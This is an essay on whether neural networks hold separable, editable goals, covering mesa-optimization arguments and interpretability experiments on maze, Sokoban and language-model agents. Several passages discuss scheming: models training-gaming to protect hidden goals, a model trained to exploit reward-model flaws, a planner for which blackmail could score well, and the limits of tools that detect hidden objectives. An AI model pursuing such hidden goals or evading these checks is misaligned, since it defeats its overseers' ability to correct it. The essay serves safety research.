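The same assumption supports what Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis in *Aiming at reward-on-the-episode as part of a power-motivated instrumental strategy*. This is the hypothesis that once a model performs well in order to protect its goal, training will stop changing the goal and improve only the model's skills. Carlsmith tests it by imagining an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Meanwhile, a machine keeps adjusting the altruist's brain to make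 good stacking more likely. If the altruism sits in a slot of its own, there is no reason for the machine to change it. But Carlsmith thinks the altruist could well end up loving good brickwork instead.

Even if a model has a cleanly separate goal slot, the goal in it might not stay fixed. Katja Grace pointed out to Carlsmith that if a model performs well because it has a secret goal of making paperclips, it would perform equally well with a secret goal of making staples, so training could let the goal drift from one to the other.

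### Why training might find one

The main argument for slots is that they save space. Robot B's table has 100 entries with five options each, which takes about 232 bits. A route-finding program takes a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits, so in this storeroom the table is shorter. On a floor of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the table grows to about 2.3 million bits, while the program stays the same length.

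Hubinger and colleagues argue that training favours compact solutions, and that a search procedure with an objective is a highly compressed version of the policy it produces. Their example is a network trained to solve a single long maze. Listing every turn could take more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a strong enough pressure towards short descriptions might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

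Their second argument is about variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, and suppose that training has P bits to spend. It can spend some of them on building a search procedure into the network, and the rest on tuning the network's responses directly. If there are N situations that each need a completely different policy, the tuning has to be divided among all of them, while the search can be used in full every time. The best amount of search is then

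x\* = argmax<sub>x</sub> [ (P − f(x))/N + x ]

where x is the number of bits that the network's own search contributes in each situation, and f(x) is what training has to spend to build it. Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x².

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
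| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

In what Hubinger and colleagues call a toy model, search is hardly worth building for one situation, but training should devote all its optimization to search when there are 20 or more. The model assumes that the situations share nothing that a common habit could exploit. It also ignores the computation needed to run the search, although they note that a network's computing power would limit how much optimization training could devote to it.

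Recent writers repeat the case without adding much to it. *Institutional AI* (2026) says that training on diverse tasks favors compact algorithms with their own internal search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) claims more cautiously that search "can be advantageous" when inputs vary widely, and adds that this applies to next-word prediction as well as reinforcement learning.

### What a slot costs

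A separate goal slot is useful only if the rest of the system can serve other goals, and that flexibility takes extra computation. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Beren Millidge compares a planner whose world model, planning procedure and reward function engineers can swap independently with a policy trained directly for one reward. The policy is much less flexible, but it takes less computation to run and doesn't need to represent facts that don't affect its reward. A robot that always travels from the south-west corner to (8, 3) needs a map of only the ten cells on its route, while a robot that could be sent anywhere needs a map of all 100. Millidge treats full separation as one end of a trade-off, and thinks that people and powerful networks are both only partly separated, to varying degrees.

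*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes Millidge and adds that engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained modules. This is weaker evidence against a separate goal slot than it seems, because a system trained as a whole can still develop modules, just as animals evolved separate hearts and livers even though selection acted on the whole animal.

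Search also takes time. Robot A checks at least 45 cells before its first move, while Robot B reads one entry. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that the compression argument leaves this out because it relies on a programmer's idea of simplicity. Programmers like short programs, and with unlimited computing time the shortest program is usually some kind of search. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it is in order. Gradient descent, by contrast, starts with a network of fixed size that performs, say, 50 steps in sequence, and adjusts its weights to give the best approximate answers within those limits. Leaving weights unused has no benefit, and any computation used to compare plans is unavailable for producing a better direct response.

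Vendrov allows that search may still have the advantage in environments with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. He also thinks humans are a poor precedent, because evolution had to fit the instructions for a brain into a limited amount of DNA, which created a pressure to compress that gradient descent lacks. He concludes that a tool AI that writes code on request may be riskier than an agent trained end to end, because it would tend to write code the way human programmers do, using explicit search over simple objectives.

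However, his argument is about search, and a system can have a slot without searching. A thermostat has one, and so does the rule "go east or west until you are in column 8, then north or south until you are in row 3". On a clear floor, this rule works as well as Robot A's program and is shorter than both the program and the table. It doesn't compare routes, but changing its two numbers to 2 and 9 sends the robot to a different square. Vendrov accepts that training could produce controllers of this kind.

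Hubinger and colleagues had already suggested that a penalty on running time would work against search. They also pointed out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it might never reach a complete search algorithm if half of one is useless. The two sides therefore agree on which factors favour search and which oppose it, but disagree about which are stronger. More recent comments on Belrose and Pope's essay frame a related dispute about scheming in the same terms, as a question of whether training resembles a *simplicity prior*, which favours programs that take few bits to specify, or a *speed prior*, which favours programs that run quickly. The answer may differ between a small network that has to respond at once and a large one that can write out its reasoning first.

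### Many situations or many goals?

The N in the toy model counts situations, but a separate goal slot is useful when *goals* vary. A network that has to reach the same dock on a million different floors would benefit from search, but there is no obvious benefit to keeping the dock separate from the search. Building the dock into every shortcut the network uses could save time.

The AI researcher John Wentworth answers, in the comments on his post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), that search itself requires different goals, because solving a hard problem usually involves solving smaller ones along the way. If Robot A needs a key before it can get to the dock, it has to find a route to the key and then one from there to the dock. One search procedure that accepts any destination can do both, and takes less space than two procedures that each accept only one.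 On this view, training could produce a slot even if the final goal never changed.

Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, so by that standard a person who considers a few dozen options is hardly searching. Wentworth uses "search" more broadly. A general search process, in Wentworth's sense, is anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, however few options it considers. Such a process has a goal slot by definition, so Vendrov's point about the computation needed to check many candidates doesn't directly count against it.

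A critic in the comments doubts that such general machinery can compete. The chess program Stockfish combines search with a great deal of specialised knowledge about which positions win. If its goal were instead to maximise the number of its pawns, the search would still run, but the knowledge that makes it fast would be useless, and the program would need to learn new shortcuts. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. Robot A, for example, can estimate the distance to any cell by counting moves as if there were no crates. The estimate from the south-west corner is nine for both (8, 3) and (2, 9), and the robot needs no retraining to calculate the second. Which kind of shortcut matters more probably depends on the task, and chess may be unusually specialised.

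Users give today's language models a huge variety of goals. It is hard to see how a network could handle this variety without keeping what it has been asked to do at least partly separate from its skills. The separation also lets a system combine a goal with new facts. In an example from Abel and Ho, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts stretching after learning that it helps.

But these are much stronger reasons to expect a slot that users fill, like `utility` in Karnofsky's program, than to expect a standing goal in a slot of its own. A standing goal is the same in every task, so training could build it into all the network's habits without also building in a way to change it. Wentworth's point about smaller problems doesn't rule this out, since a network could store its temporary aims in a slot even if the process that chooses them is messy.

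### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope also reject a more general view, which they call *goal realism*. It holds that goals are fundamental to explaining behaviour, and that an AI does what it does because of some underlying goal. They favour *goal reductionism*, which holds that talk of goals is just a way of categorising patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not find it useful to summarise them as a goal.

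Belrose and Pope introduce the distinction to answer an argument for expecting schemers. According to that argument, many kinds of goals could give a model a reason to scheme, while doing well without scheming requires a fairly specific goal, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that similar counting would predict that networks never learn arithmetic. Researchers trained a network on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Nearly every way of answering those 992 correctly gets most of the others wrong, but the network learned to add. A defender could say that goals are different because they sit in a slot that training might fill with almost anything. Belrose and Pope argue that this defence fails if there is no slot. Several commenters replied that the counting argument still works if simpler possibilities are given more weight, and that this weighting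 also explains why the network learned to add.

A reductionist could also reduce a goal to a mechanism inside the system, such as Robot A's two stored numbers, rather than to behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply in a footnote that a goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation, which suggests that behaviour is more basic. That inference is doubtful, because the same reasoning would apply to a car's fuel. The fuel level can't change without changing how far the car would go on some possible trip, but fuel is still a liquid in the tank, not a way of categorising trips.

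They also argue that no goal in the physical world has perfectly precise contents. A frog that snaps at flies could be after flies or small black dots, and the mouse that Rajcic and Søgaard describe could be after this cheese or any cheese. That may be right, but it doesn't count against slots, because a technician can overwrite Robot A's numbers without deciding whether they stand for a cell or the dock in it.

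Even if reductionists are right that a network contains only heuristics, those heuristics may fit together so well that assuming a goal is the best way to predict what the network will do next. Imagine a chess program that has never promoted a pawn to a knight, because a queen has always been better. Its past habits give no reason to expect it to choose a knight. But if it is trying to win, we should expect it to choose one in the rare position where only a knight wins. If it does so in many such positions, its heuristics amount in practice to pursuing a win. Carlsmith likewise says that messy goal-directedness is compatible with worries about AI seeking power, and gives humans as his example.

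### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope go further and argue that even a system with an explicit inner objective may not pursue it. They imagine a system that plans a hospital's operations. A language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system searches and has an explicit objective, so it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

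The system's behaviour depends heavily on which plans the language model tends to propose. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, and that the classifier rates this plan as the safest because past plans that mentioned cleaning led to few lawsuits. With N = 10 proposals, such a plan comes up about 1 per cent of the time, and the system nearly always picks a cautious version of an ordinary operation. With N = 1,000 it comes up 63 per cent of the time, and with N = 10,000 almost always. Increasing N can therefore take the hospital from operating carefully to not operating at all, even though the objective stays the same.

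More search doesn't make the system better at avoiding lawsuits, since patients who never get their operations may well sue. Belrose and Pope add that it wouldn't produce cunning plans either. Blackmailing the administrator into cancelling all surgery might prevent lawsuits, but the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans, and a plan with even more cleaning would score higher than one with blackmail.

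The example shows that an objective and a search aren't enough to make a system pursue what the objective is supposed to measure. The inner objective is still relevant. The planner has a goal slot, because replacing the classifier with one that estimates the length of an operation would make the same machinery choose short operations. The label "minimise lawsuits" is misleading, since the slot contains "look like past plans that didn't lead to lawsuits".

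The planner is also harmless in this way because it scores the wording of a plan and never predicts the results. If it had an accurate version of Karnofsky's `predict` function and scored the number of lawsuits it predicted, endless cleaning could score badly and blackmail could score well. Belrose and Pope accept that a real inner optimizer would look different from their example, but they think it would still use an internal classifier's scores to select computations. They ask why such a classifier should give its highest scores to competent plans unlike anything in training, when the classifiers that engineers build on purpose don't. The question is fair for a classifier that works alone, but a system that also has a good world model can score outcomes, and a very unfamiliar plan can produce a familiar outcome, such as a month without lawsuits.

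### Rewriting the goal

If a trained network does have a goal slot, engineers could in principle find it and change what it contains. Wentworth calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". Engineers would first find the network's internal concept for whatever the AI ought to aim at, such as what its user intends. They would then find the network's search process and direct it towards that concept.

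This requires the network to have a search process that accepts different targets, and to use concepts that people can recognise. Wentworth argues that if both conditions hold, engineers can set the AI's goal directly and don't have to worry that training gave it an unintended one. They would still have to choose a good target, and he doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. With the hospital planner, engineers could also connect the search to a concept that looks like "what the user intends" but responds only to the superficial features of plans that pleased users in the past.

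The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that a network limited to 10<sup>15</sup> computational operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of its intelligence would then lie in how it generated them. Changing the rule for choosing among the plans wouldn't change how the network generates them. In the hospital, this would be like replacing the classifier while keeping a language model that never proposes a good operation. Wentworth replied that generating plans largely consists of searching on smaller problems. Engineers would change the target of only the outermost search, which would pass suitable smaller targets to the others. Shah accepted that a network could work this way and that the method might then succeed, but he still expected real systems to be more specialised.

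Without a separate goal slot, engineers can't change a system's goal by editing one place. The robot that stores each cell's distance from the dock needs 83 new numbers when the dock moves, and in a large network nobody knows which weights correspond to those numbers. Engineers would have to change the goal by further training, which is how Belrose and Pope think people should approach AI goals anyway. They expect a model trained on examples of some goal to pursue a similar one, so engineers would study and change the training data. They acknowledge that data can contain conflicting patterns, and that nobody yet knows which of these a model will follow in situations unlike those in training.

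## What has been found inside trained networks?

Researchers have looked for goals inside several trained networks, and in some they have tried to change what they found. The kind of evidence each experiment produced matters, because a network can contain information about a goal that it doesn't use, or use such information without storing it in a dedicated location.

### Three grades of evidence

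A version of Robot C with a camera could learn to drive to a dock that is in a different place on every run. To find out whether its network has a slot for the dock's position, its engineers could collect three grades of evidence.

The weakest evidence comes from *decoding*. The engineers record the network's activity on many runs and train a probe to predict the dock's location from it. If the probe is accurate on new runs, the network holds that information. But the camera also shows the robot every crate on the floor, and a probe might locate those just as easily, so decoding the dock's location doesn't show that the dock is the robot's goal.

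A stronger grade is *influence*. The engineers alter the activity that the probe reads, and the robot moves differently. This shows that the activity affects behaviour, but cutting a random wire would also change how the robot moves, so the engineers need to try random alterations of the same size as a comparison.

The strongest evidence is *redirection*, in which the engineers alter the activity so that it stands for (2, 9), and the robot then drives competently to (2, 9) from any starting point and around any crate. Only redirection shows a goal slot, because only it shows that the same machinery will work for a new outcome.

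Even redirection can be ambiguous. An engineer who writes (2, 9) into the network may have given the robot a new goal, or may have left its old goal of reaching the dock in place and given it a false belief about where the dock is. The robot drives to the same cell either way. To tell these apart, the engineer could try to send the robot to its charging point while using a probe to check that the network still represents the dock's location correctly.

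### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that another group had trained, by reward, to find cheese in 100,000 randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In tests where the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

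They collected about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. Three distances predicted with 82 per cent accuracy whether it would. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which should make no difference to a good planner, since only the number of steps counts in a maze. The network seems to have two goals, and the straight-line distance to the cheese helps determine which one it pursues. This is fairly messy goal-directedness in Carlsmith's sense.

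About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Each grid, called a *channel*, works like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues decoded the cheese's location without a probe. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that had high values wherever the cheese was.

To test whether those 11 channels influenced behaviour, they replaced the channels' values with values recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the preferred move changed in 11 per cent. So the channels affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

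Mini and colleagues then tried to redirect the network by setting one number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it. Averaged over all the squares of medium-sized mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

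Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a network with a 0.695 chance of making each move correctly has only a 2.6 per cent chance of making ten correct moves in a row, although it could leave the path and return. The network was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they didn't find.

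The experiment therefore shows that the edits influenced the network's behavior and partly redirected it, but it leaves open whether they changed a goal or a belief. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the network ignore the cheese, much as if it were hidden. Adding it didn't make the network more likely to go to the cheese. These results suggest that the edits more likely changed the network's perception of the cheese than its goal.

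The pull towards the corner is a better candidate for a standing goal, since it came from training and nothing in the new mazes called for it. Mini and colleagues constructed a similar edit that strengthened this pull, but subtracting the edit didn't weaken it, and they hadn't found a way to do so.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. The game is hard to play well without planning ahead.

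Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned Sokoban from reward alone, without being given a world model or a search procedure. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever would, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Together, the predictions usually traced connected paths from the boxes to the targets.

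The paths also developed as a plan would. They grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded paths became more accurate as it waited.

The researchers next built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that the probe would read "never" on the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. When the agent had to choose where to walk, edits succeeded 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent for random edits of the same size. When it had to choose where to push a box, they succeeded 56 to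 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random edits.

This is good evidence that the network stores a plan and that editing the plan redirects the agent. But like adding a crate to Robot A's map, the edits change the route and not the targets where the boxes end up, so they aren't evidence of a goal slot.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network of this type represents its moves about 50 steps in advance. The network also paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute.

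Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the planning happens. They found 59 channels that hold the plan directly. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box right when the box reaches that square. Clearing the values these channels carried from one step to the next lowered the proportion of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Clearing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while clearing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

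The network's connections copy a "right" mark onto the next square to the right, so a path grows a few squares at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If there are two paths for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other. The network has in effect learned part of a world model, since its connections encode where each push will take a box.

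Editing the channels directly also controlled the agent more reliably than using probes to guide the edits. Direct edits to the agent-movement channels made the agent take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for probe-based edits. For box movement, the figures were 86 and 83 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes put some weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can be accurate whether it reads a cause of the behaviour or a by-product.

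They conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and that this settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The evidence that the network searches is strong, but its objective is harder to locate. They suggest that the values in the plan channels also serve as the network's estimate of how good each move is. These values differ from the training reward in one harmless respect. The reward subtracted 0.1 for each step, but the plan values don't record path length. The network still prefers short paths because a short path usually joins a box to a target before a long one does.

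On this interpretation, the objective is spread over the map, like the distances in the robot that always steps towards a lower number. But the Sokoban network draws a new map for every level, starting partly from the targets. Eight other channels mostly mark where the targets, the boxes and the agent are. If researchers wrote a false target into those channels and the agent pushed a box onto it, they would have redirected the agent to a new location. The scores above measure only whether an edit produced a chosen move, not whether it redirected the agent in this way. Even a successful redirection would leave the rule "put boxes on targets" unchanged, and nothing in these results indicates where someone could replace it with "keep boxes off targets".

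### A language model on a grid

Language models are much larger, so the evidence about their goals is patchier. Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The probes that located the goal square also produced a rough map of the whole grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network used as a probe correctly classified 76 per cent of cells as agent, goal, wall or open floor. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activity, correctly classified 39 per cent from the same data.

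The model writes out some reasoning before each move. The probes' accuracy on the map fell from 75 per cent before this reasoning to 60 per cent after it. A separate decoder predicted the next ten moves all at once, and its accuracy on the first move rose from 42 to 66 per cent. It was better at longer sequences before the reasoning, when it got the first five moves exactly right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the layout of the grid and towards the immediate choice.

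Arghal and colleagues also checked the model's mistakes against the decoded maps. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. They take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, at about 87 per cent to 82. Also, on a fairly open floor, two of the four moves are often correct, so some of the agreement between moves and maps would occur by chance.

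The findings so far all come from decoding. To test whether the decoded information influences the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did change it, but only at the *tokens* (the chunks of text a model processes) that spelled out the grid, or at the last token before the answer. The result at the grid tokens is weak evidence of redirection, because copying every layer there amounts to showing the model the other grid, and any system that can read a grid would pass that test.

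The same study included a behavioural experiment with keys. In some grids the model had to fetch a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it succeeded every time. Other grids had a key but no door, and the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Under 3 per cent of its moves were wrong, but three quarters of those took it towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

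Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because of the games it read about in training. If so, the goal stated in the prompt isn't the only influence on the model's moves. The key has a similar effect to the corner in the maze network, where a tendency left over from training also competes with the current task.

### Steering that did no better than chance

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested the same model on a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a door, which this time it had to open. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

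A probe could estimate how decided the model was from the last 12 tokens before an interruption. Its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a method that used only the length of the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choice by editing the activity at those tokens, and also by editing the text.

| Edit | How often the model switched to the intended move |
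|---|---|
| Push the activity in a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Push it equally far in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replace part of the activity with activity from a run that favoured that move | 0% |
| Replace all the activity at the 12 tokens | 20.8% |
| Add a sentence saying that move is correct, when the model is undecided | 100% |
| Add the same sentence when the model is at least 95% decided | 62.5% |

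Targeted steering did no better than random steering, so it fails the test for influence. Replacing all the activity had some effect, but a single sentence that named a move had far more. A neutral sentence that didn't name a move changed the model's choice only 9.6 per cent of the time, so the model was responding to the sentence's content.

Okcu and colleagues say these results don't show that the activity plays no causal role. They tried only certain layers and certain kinds of edit. They also had no *positive control*, meaning an edit already known to steer this model, so they can't tell whether the activity has no effect or the technique was too crude to reveal one. The probe measured how decided the model was, but the edits were meant to change which move it preferred. And the model still had access to all its earlier reasoning, which may be why altering the last 12 tokens did so little.

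None of these edits targeted the goal square. The experiment measures control over a single move, and a system with a working goal slot could fail it.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

The clearest case of redirection in a language model comes from a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes couplets. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) breaks the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. When the model was given a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote any of the second line, which it ended with "rabbit".

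When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also inserted a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, the model wrote a different line that led sensibly to "green". It used the same skill at composing lines to reach a new ending, as a system with a goal slot would.

The slot holds its content for one line of verse, so this is a temporary aim rather than a standing goal. It fits Wentworth's suggestion that a system that solves problems in stages needs somewhere to store its intermediate targets. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations like this one hold only for the prompt the researchers analysed, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights applies to every input.

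### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a probability p that a network has a goal slot, and that her methods would find a slot with probability d if there were one. If her methods never raise a false alarm and she finds nothing, the probability of a slot becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is one half and d is 0.95, the answer is about 5 per cent, and she can be fairly confident there is no slot. If d is 0.3, the answer is 41 per cent, and she has learned very little. Nobody knows what d is for a large language model, but there are several reasons to think it is low.

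Results depend heavily on the tool. Someone who had tried only the simpler of Arghal and colleagues' two probes would have concluded that GPT-OSS-20B has hardly any map of the grid. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refined version of a technique for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their preliminary tests, this version detected intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier ones, so a researcher using an earlier version might have reported that some of the steps were absent.

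Networks also tend to store the same information in several places. The maze network tracked cheese in at least 11 channels and apparently elsewhere too, so when one channel was edited, the rest worked against the change. This redundancy may also explain Arghal and colleagues' 456 failures with single layers. If a technician overwrote one of Robot A's coordinates and the software restored it from a backup, the robot would still go to (8, 3), and the technician might wrongly conclude that the number did not affect the destination.

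Standing goals pose a further problem for probes. A probe learns by comparing runs in which the right answer differs. The original Robot C always goes to (8, 3), so a probe can't learn what that destination looks like in the network's activity. All the decoding results above concern things that varied, such as the position of the cheese or the goal square. But people who deny that tools have goals usually mean *standing* goals, which don't vary. Researchers can compare networks that have different goals, as Rajcic and Søgaard tried to do, but two networks may store the same information in different ways.

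### Planting a goal and looking for it

One way to estimate d is to deliberately train a goal into a model and test whether people who haven't been told the goal can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on invented documents describing flaws in *reward models*, the programs developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that the documents described but that it had never been trained to exploit. This suggests it had acquired something more general than a list of habits, roughly an aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

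Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had done to it. Three uncovered the objective. The fourth, which could chat with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. One successful team noticed the model adding chocolate where it didn't belong and examined which features were active at the time. Those features, which at first seemed to be about chocolate, responded to descriptions of flaws in reward models.

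On the scale used here, that is decoding. The teams had to identify the objective, not replace it, so their success doesn't show that the model kept it in a slot. It is still encouraging that people can sometimes find a goal they weren't told to look for. But the result is little evidence of the value of d for internal methods alone, because searching the training data also helped the teams a great deal, and a goal that arose by accident would have no set of documents describing it.

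### How far the tools can be trusted

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks function, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

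Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and it bases some of its product monitors on them. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaved, often to find out what the model was "thinking" at the time. It doesn't consider the translation tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A tool that often misses things can still be useful for monitoring and investigation, because catching some bad behaviour is better than catching none, but certifying that a model has no hidden goal would require a tool that rarely misses anything.

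The need for such tools is still growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In Okcu and colleagues' experiments, the written reasoning was by far the easiest place to influence what a model did next, but developers have less of it to read when a model can work without it.

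## Can a network with no goal representation be dangerous?

Even if researchers searched a network with a tool that rarely missed anything and found no goal representation, they would still have to decide whether to let the network operate near people. Robot B poses the same problem on a small scale, since its engineers know everything in its table and none of it stands for the dock.

### Turning a planner into a table

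Robot A's planner can write Robot B's table:

```
compile(map, goal):
    for each cell on the map:
        if the cell is the goal: table[cell] = stay
        otherwise: table[cell] = first move of plan(cell, map, goal)
    return table
```

The engineers run this once and copy the table into Robot B without the planner, the map or the goal. If Robot A replans in every cell, the two robots make the same moves as long as the map and the goal stay the same.

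They also do the same harm. Suppose someone mistakenly enters the coordinates of an open stairwell instead of the dock's. Robot A carries each parcel to the stairwell and drops it, endangering the people downstairs. Robot B, with a table compiled from the same mistake, does the same, although nothing in it refers to a stairwell.

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström add the condition that the planner must find the shortest routes. Suppose a planner that doesn't do this proposes, from each of two neighbouring cells, a detour that starts by entering the other. Either detour would reach the dock if the robot followed it to the end, but a table that keeps only the first move from each cell sends the robot back and forth between the two forever.

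### How big would the table have to be?

In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots should work this way in general. His *universal plans* fix in advance what a robot will do in every situation it could meet, so it can react at once when something changes. Ginsberg replied in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such plans would be impossibly large. The storeroom example shows why they would be so large.

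| What the table has to cover | Entries |
|---|---|
| 100 cells, one dock | 100 |
| 100 cells, any of 100 docks | 10,000 |
| The same, with 20 doors that may be open or shut | about 10 billion |
| The same, with 40 doors | about 11 quadrillion |

Each door doubles the size of the table, because the best move may depend on whether that door is open. With 20 doors, the table takes about 3 gigabytes and fits on a phone. With 40, it takes about 3 million gigabytes, whereas Robot A's map needs only 40 extra facts.

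A designer could replace the table with a circuit of logic gates, which can exploit patterns in the entries. Ginsberg showed by counting that this doesn't help with most tables. With n yes-or-no sensors there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible situations. Even if the robot only has to decide whether or not to act, there are 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> possible plans. But the number of circuits with g gates is at most

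16<sup>g</sup> × (g + n)<sup>2g + 1</sup>

because each gate is one of 16 types, and each of the 2g + 1 connections starts at one of the g gates or n sensors. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g has to be about 31,000 when there are 20 sensors and about 15 billion when there are 40.

Ginsberg also gave an example of a response that is hard to store in advance. A person is trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. Eventually the person might carry both blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on where the baby is and whose baby it is. But Ginsberg didn't deny that designers could prepare a machine for every reasonably likely contingency. Such a machine could do a great deal of damage before an unlikely contingency arose.

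Chapman answered in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary plans, and that useful plans aren't arbitrary. The same count would show that vision is impossible, since most functions of a million pixels would also need an absurdly large circuit. Ginsberg had mentioned the problem of stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program with a central circuit of 152 gates that copies any tower of labelled blocks, and demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10<sup>56</sup> possible arrangements.

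Blockhead uses only a few markers, which it moves around the image. One marks the next block to copy, and another marks a block elsewhere with the same label. If other blocks are on top of that one, Blockhead moves them to the table one at a time. It then adds the block to its copy and moves the first marker up. It can act correctly in every arrangement without a world model because it ignores nearly everything in the scene.

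Anyone can give Blockhead a new goal by rearranging the tower it copies. Only the tower specifies the whole goal, so a researcher who searched the circuit for it would find just a marker on a single block.

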